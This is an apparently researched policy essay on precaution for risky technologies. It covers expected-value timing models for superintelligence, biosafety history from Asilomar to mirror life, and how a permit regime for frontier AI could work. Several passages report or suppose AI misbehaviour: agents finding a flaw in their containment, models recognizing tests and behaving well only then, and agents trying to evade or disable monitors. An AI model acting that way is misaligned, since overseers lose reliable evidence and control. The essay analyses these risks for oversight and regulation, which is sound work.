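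Stewart also offers a rule that combines trade-offs with caution. The first step keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability the evidence allows, and the second chooses from those the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the worked example with L at 100, suppose people agree only that the risk lies between 0.1 and 20 percent and that waiting would halve it. Building now is better at 0.1 percent and waiting is better at 20 percent, so both options pass the first step. Both have their lowest expected value at 20 percent, −19.2 for building now and −9.3 for waiting, so the second step selects waiting, whereas maximin selected building now. If the society could abandon the project without loss, Stewart's rule would select that instead.

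The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximizing expected value second. The disagreement matters for Stewart's example of slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay better lives for millions of people.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Some economists and philosophers prefer to assume probabilities and see what follows. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Under this model, society should keep using the AI as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, does not exceed the yearly growth. Jones values a year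 of American life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption.

That value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit, but when γ is 2, it has a ceiling.

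If the yearly risk is 1 percent, society should use AI until the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times annual consumption. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not use the AI for either value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the lesson is how sharply the answer changes between them.

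A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10 percent or, in the extreme case economists call a singularity, makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
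|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies so little risk because well-being in the model has a maximum. When γ is 2, present well-being is 6 and the maximum is 7, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of the difference anyway. This is Gardiner's second condition in mathematical form, since people who are already comfortable have little to gain from more consumption. Longer life can justify more risk because a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both reduce the chance of dying, so people can trade one against the other directly. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances.

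Jones acknowledges that the models omit spending on safety and the option of delaying until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the analysis to pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) centers his argument on longer life. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because about 170,000 people already die every day. In the worked example, abandoning the project therefore no longer has a value of zero.

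The working paper counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes they have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies. Launching at once then increases expected lifespan for any risk of extinction below about 97 percent, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is greater than 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

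An acceptable gamble may still be worth postponing. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk and r the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to wait is

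t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. At first, the risk falls by about two percentage points a year, which barely makes up for the 2.5 percent of people who die annually. The table shows how the best wait varies.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
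|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Some of these results depend heavily on further assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, launching immediately is best under the basic model. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent annually, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom also counts each additional year slightly less than the one before, which makes the best wait 4.4 years.

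A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once developers can study the finished system directly. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom does not treat this as a policy recommendation, because governments might implement a pause badly and nobody fully controls the timing.

Bostrom and Jones both compare superintelligence with a world in which death rates stay much as they are. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-aging treatments from another source could push the best launch date back considerably. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. The models' results therefore depend on both how dangerous superintelligence is and whether it is the only realistic route to much longer lives.

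### Whether future generations count

A ten-year delay greatly harms people alive today, because many of them will die before it ends. If every future generation counts equally, the same delay takes away only a small part of humanity's very long future, while extinction takes away all of it. In the worked example, counting future people greatly increases L relative to C. If L were a million, lowering the risk by just 0.00002 percentage points would make waiting worthwhile. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this view if they reduced the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper leaves the question for future work.

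Jones found that giving more weight to the future can favor either caution or risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. In the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on death rates, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves them. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives that growth great weight. Jones shows that the argument also works without permanently faster growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespan doubles the eventual population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

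The surprising result assumes that the choice is between using AI now and never getting its medical benefits. If a later and safer system could provide the same benefits, waiting would deprive only the people who died in the meantime, and future generations would again favor delay. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. The many people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk than the table allows.

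Whom to count is a moral choice, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not claim to settle it. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter defending it wrote that they would not, all things considered, endorse its focus on existing people. In a separate reply, a commenter observed that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people not yet conceived, and care relatively little about living people in other countries.

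Even if a government counted only its own living citizens, their interests would conflict. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while those who are young, healthy and comfortable would lose less by waiting.

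## How precaution worked with organisms that could spread

Waiting is justified only if people learn or prepare enough in the meantime. Biologists have had to decide whether to wait when working with organisms that could multiply after escaping, since even one escape might be impossible to reverse. They learned within a few years that most of what they had feared from recombinant DNA was very unlikely. For gene drives and mirror life, however, the experiment that would show whether the fears are justified could also cause the harm.

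### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and carry cancer-causing genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group admitted that it was judging a potential risk, because there were few experimental data.

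The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. In *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead under containment matched to their estimated risk. They advised against a few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, until better containment was available.

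The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice with microbes |
| P2 | Limited access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, controlled entry and air pressure that keeps air flowing inward |
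| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, gas-tight cabinets and showers on the way out |

A second scale covered biological containment, which means using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. With an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA in a natural environment. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals or people. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To copy random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

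The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding money, so they did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced several bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed.

Evidence soon suggested that the hazard was smaller than scientists had feared. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that the standard strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then tested a bad case in a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in mice into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the standard strain.

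James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake, but he based that judgment on evidence nobody had in 1974. The pause lasted only about seven months. The guidelines tied each precaution to an estimate of risk, so the NIH could loosen the precautions as the estimates fell.

### What Asilomar left out

The conference's broader implications are still controversial, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The organizers confined the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Most participants wanted to do the experiments, and people who lived near the laboratories had no representatives. Later in 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

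The narrow agenda helped the participants agree within four days, because biologists knew how to design and test containment. But it also meant that they discussed how to do the work safely and took for granted that it should be done.

### The Cambridge review board

The public first got a real say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a special facility for recombinant DNA research. A local weekly newspaper ran an exposé about the dispute, and the city council held a hearing on June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, residents flooded City Hall, high school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and professors and deans testified.

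After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Less dangerous work could continue. The council also asked the city manager to set up a review board.

Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The manager rejected this plan in a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), saying it would create antagonism. He was also wary of letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. He chose residents from different backgrounds, including a member of a neighborhood committee and a Catholic nun. The city's health commissioner was the first chair, followed by Daniel Hayes, who ran a heating-oil business.

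The seven residents met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. They questioned scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial in which supporters and opponents cross-examined each other. The researchers had stopped work while the city deliberated. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write local rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the pause as an admission of guilt.

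The board reported on December 21, 1976. It concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further safeguards:

- Each institution had to write a manual of procedures and train its staff.
- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria at least as weak as EK2, even where the NIH accepted a stronger strain.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their bacteria and test new organisms for antibiotic resistance.
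- Institutions had to monitor, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a representative of the community.

The board also argued that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it.

The Cambridge City Council had already extended the moratorium by three months. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the leading opponent of the research, asked for another 90 days in January 1977 and got 30. In February, after a seven-month moratorium, the council wrote the board's safeguards into an ordinance. The Harvard Crimson reported that the vote was unanimous, with support even from Vellucci, who had fought for a ban.

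The board let the research proceed, but its safeguards were stricter than the NIH's, and the ordinance gave them the force of law. The rules did not drive the industry away. The city adopted new rules for commercial work in 1981, and the biotechnology company Biogen moved in the following year. The episode also showed that people without scientific training could master a technical dispute in a few months if they had the time and could question experts from both sides.

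### Gene drives

A gene usually has a 50 percent chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. An engineered gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, but a drive released in one country could spread to its neighbors.

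The main international forum for this problem is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. Its members took up the subject gradually (Legal Planet, 2018). They set up an expert group on synthetic biology in 2014, and a report the following year warned of "potential undesired consequences" from gene drives. In 2016 they noted that their earlier call for a precautionary approach to synthetic biology could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

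Campaigners wanted a moratorium on releases. In November 2018, the members met in Egypt and agreed on something milder. Their decision, which Down To Earth quotes, calls on governments to apply a precautionary approach and to consider releasing these organisms, even for experiments, only under certain conditions:

- Someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
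- Measures are in place to avoid or minimize harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, the people responsible have sought or obtained the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that the groups that had wanted a moratorium still hailed the decision as a landmark. Legal Planet, however, denied that the decision's language was restrictive. The wording allows both readings. The decision sets demanding conditions for a release, but it only "calls upon" governments to meet them, and "where appropriate" lets governments judge when they need consent. In Manson's terms, the knowledge condition is easy to meet, since uncertainty alone is enough to trigger precaution, but the remedy is weak.

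The dispute continued in 2024, when the members adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance as a turning point. Third World Network, a critic of the technology, complained that countries exporting modified organisms had resisted further monitoring of new developments in synthetic biology. In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. It adopted a policy that observers saw as supporting case-by-case decisions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

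Accounts differ on how far governments had agreed about synthetic biology after talks in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026) reported widespread consensus on matters including synthetic biology. Third World Network reported that the draft decision was still full of brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. The Convention's members adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Armenia that October, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

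Better evidence would help, but it is hard to get safely. Researchers can study a gene drive in caged mosquitoes, but cage experiments cannot show how it would spread through a wild population. A field trial could, but if the drive works as intended, the trial may become a permanent release. Some researchers are therefore designing drives that die out after a number of generations.

### Mirror life

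Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars for DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse all of them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously seen creating it as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognize molecules by their shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, but a robust one might still find enough to spread. The scientists estimated that the technology was at least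 a decade away. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they did not believe anyone was actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

It is uncertain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Scientists can study how the body responds to individual mirror molecules, but they cannot safely build the whole organism to find out. A 2026 strategy from the research organization RAND argues that people must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible afterwards. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes the strategy's findings.

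The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall go further, arguing that if a laboratory escape could be existential, "even the remotest possibility" of one must be taken seriously (quoted in Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*). Taken alone, that reasoning resembles Manson's catastrophe principle, which can rule out every option. The case against mirror life is stronger because its critics describe a plausible mechanism and because a ban would have relatively minor drawbacks. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but they can be made without living mirror cells. It is hard to see how such a ban could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, so the ban passes Steel's consistency test more easily than a long halt to AI training does.

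Deciding which research to allow is harder when the work stops short of making a living cell. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins could help produce drugs, but it would also be a step toward making a mirror bacterium. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, T. Zhu discussed whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop (listed in *Mirror Life*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

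A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational design unless it involves foreign entities of concern, and according to a footnote, stopping all American organizations would take a new law.

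By September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should do so yet, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens, says the new American policy on high-risk pathogen research might prove too lax or too strict.

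### How far the comparison with AI goes

As with these technologies, some of the people who understand frontier AI best have warned about it, and a sufficiently serious failure might be irreversible. But in 1974, eleven scientists could halt a line of research with a letter because few laboratories could do the work and no company was yet selling a product based on it. Mirror life is in a similar position today. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete for customers and have investors who expect a return, so a company that stops alone may lose business to its rivals.

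Without new laws, governments also have less power over developers that don't need public money. The 1976 guidelines and the 2026 policy on mirror organisms both depend on the government's power to withhold research grants. That threat means little to a company that pays for its own training runs. The Cambridge ordinance did not depend on grants, but it applied only within the city, and a company can train a model in one place and use it almost anywhere.

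Containment is also harder to inspect for AI. An inspector can check the airflow in a P3 laboratory, and a microbiologist can measure how many weakened bacteria survive. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can look for flaws in their containment. OpenAI's agents found one in their test environment that the company did not know about. An inspector would have to anticipate routes that a capable model might discover by itself. Software does have one advantage over a mosquito population, in that a company can shut down the copies it controls, as OpenAI eventually did.

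The greatest difference may be how long evidence stays useful. The standard strain of *E. coli* was essentially the same organism in 1974 and 1980, so each reassuring experiment added to the evidence from earlier ones. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a test that one model passes may provide little evidence about the next. Developers can study weaker models fairly safely, much as biologists study gene drives in cages, but the worst fears are about abilities those models lack.

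Mirror-life research has a clear stopping point, just before anyone creates a mirror cell that can reproduce. AI capabilities improve by degrees, and researchers disagree about which step, if any, would be irreversible. Matching containment to estimated risk, as the NIH did, is therefore easier to adapt to AI than a ban on one final step. But the NIH was able to relax its rules because experiments had shown that the bacteria were safer than people feared. An AI developer would need comparably strong evidence about each new model to do the same.

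## What a developer would have to show before going ahead

A permit system would make evidence of safety a legal requirement. A developer would apply to a regulator before taking a risky step, as drug companies and reactor operators do, and wait for approval. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no such approval. To require it, a legislature would have to decide which models the rule covers, who has to prove what, when a developer must apply, what suspends a permit and who hears an appeal. A lax rule on any of these points could make strict rules on the others ineffective.

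### Which models need a permit

The simplest approach is to apply the rule above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, so everyone knows in advance whether it needs a permit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

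A rule set at that level can miss leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had also used less computation in its first stage of training than the model before it, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

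Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded that threshold. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in the same article that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most companies. Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut would lose its effect in about two years.

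A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Some companies have published safety frameworks in which they name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum explains. To test for one of these abilities, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. This comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but the measurements are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a rule applied at 24 hours, nobody could say whether it covered that model. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on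 track to play the role policymakers expected.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers a measure available earlier. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replies that pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

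The rule could instead apply to companies. Once a developer's total computing power, research spending or revenue passed a certain level, the rule would cover all its models, including those it never releases. Kaplan gives this approach some indirect support. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and producing training data use so much of it. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better guide to its position than the size of any one training run.

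| Basis for coverage | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the model | The developer knows the figure in advance | Misses capable models with efficient training |
| Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Closest to the danger itself | Tests are imprecise and need a trained model |
| Size of the company | Includes unreleased models | Misses small developers and includes harmless models |

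The methods work better together. A regulator could use company size to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need a permit. A low compute threshold would also cover smaller developers that train an unusually large model.

### Who has to prove what

Under a precautionary permit, the developer has to show that the risk is below a stated limit, and the regulator refuses if the evidence is inconclusive. A proposal can include demanding tests and still leave the burden of proof with the regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or licensed auditors would then test the model, and the regulator could ban its release if it proved too dangerous.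 On that description, inconclusive results would seem to favor the developer, whereas the same results would lead to refusal under a precautionary permit.

Either system needs a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and size of harm that the decision-maker will accept. Under American and European guidance for certifying airliners, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The limit for reactors can be looser partly because a containment building may keep a damaged core from harming anyone outside.

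Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the reactor figure. Suppose a government borrowed that figure and accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a developer would permanently lose control of its systems. Over a century, the chance would be about 1 percent. If five developers each took the same independent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be almost 5 percent. Few people would accept that chance of an irreversible catastrophe as a normal business risk. Any government setting a threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole industry.

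### The argument a developer would submit

Manufacturers show that an airliner meets the limit by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If a crash requires three systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. A language model has no parts with known failure rates that an engineer could combine like this.

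AI developers therefore rely more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, such as "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low", and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several less pervasive kinds of misalignment.

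Layers of protection strengthen a safety case only if one can hold when another fails. Suppose there were a 5 percent chance that a model had dangerous aims that nobody had detected, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If the two were independent, the combined risk would be 1 percent. But a model that can hide its aims from evaluators may also know how to evade monitoring. If the same skill always defeated both layers, the risk would be 5 percent. Reviewers should look for such shared weaknesses.

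They also need to know what the conclusion means. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt at a safety case, rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator could not enforce a limit stated in these words without deciding what probabilities they stand for.

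### What tests can establish

Testing can put a number on some of the claims in a safety case. Suppose a model has the same small chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

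After n trials without failure, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if the model fails once. To show a rate below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion trials. If each took an hour and the developer ran 10,000 copies of the model at once, the test would last 34 years.

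A test like this also rejects many models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as the limit requires, but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 95 percent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 585,000. Even a model that passed might fail often if it were widely used. At 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, a model that handled ten million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day.

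The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer could reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 300 independent trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Real users will also find situations outside those 300.

More trials do not help if the model behaves differently during testing. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials then show how it ordinarily behaves, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, a perfect record is compatible with any failure rate in real use. The regulator would not know how many of the tests the model had recognized.

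Developers take this possibility seriously. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice evaluations more often than it believes. 机器之心 reports that, of four recent Claude models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored best in an automated audit for misalignment but also scored highest for awareness of being tested. It may have behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Pachocki expects the problem to grow as models improve.

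Developers can also gather evidence by monitoring models during real work or by testing the monitoring itself. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable them, but that most testing still takes place inside the companies. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

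### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how permit applications might fare. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

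Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

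METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. A permit office would have had to decide before most of that evidence existed.

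In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report and was written with much greater access to nonpublic data than METR had before. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In all three cases, a regulator could have let Anthropic go ahead if it only had to decide whether the risk was probably low. If Anthropic had to demonstrate that the risk was low, the regulator would have had good reason to refuse in at least the first two cases, even without believing that the models were dangerous.

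### Training, internal use and release

If the law required approval only before release, companies could use their strongest models internally for months without permission. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. He gives the delay as an example of caution, because Anthropic used the time to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks. But a release permit would not have limited the company's internal use of the models during those months.

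The gap between internal and public models is now considerable. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心. The same article reports that OpenAI had an unreleased model that month with a lower pretraining loss than its public GPT-6.2 Astra (0.732 against 0.761). If a company kept its strongest models for internal use, a rule that covered only releases would never apply to them. It would also give companies a reason to keep dangerous models inside, where people could still lose control of them.

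Recursive self-improvement would also begin with internal use. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate was very uncertain and ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the developer has examined the model, a review at release comes too late to affect that step.

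Anthropic reviews its models before deploying them internally, but it can change its own review process. Nathan Calvin complains that the company's newer "frontier compliance framework" has no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

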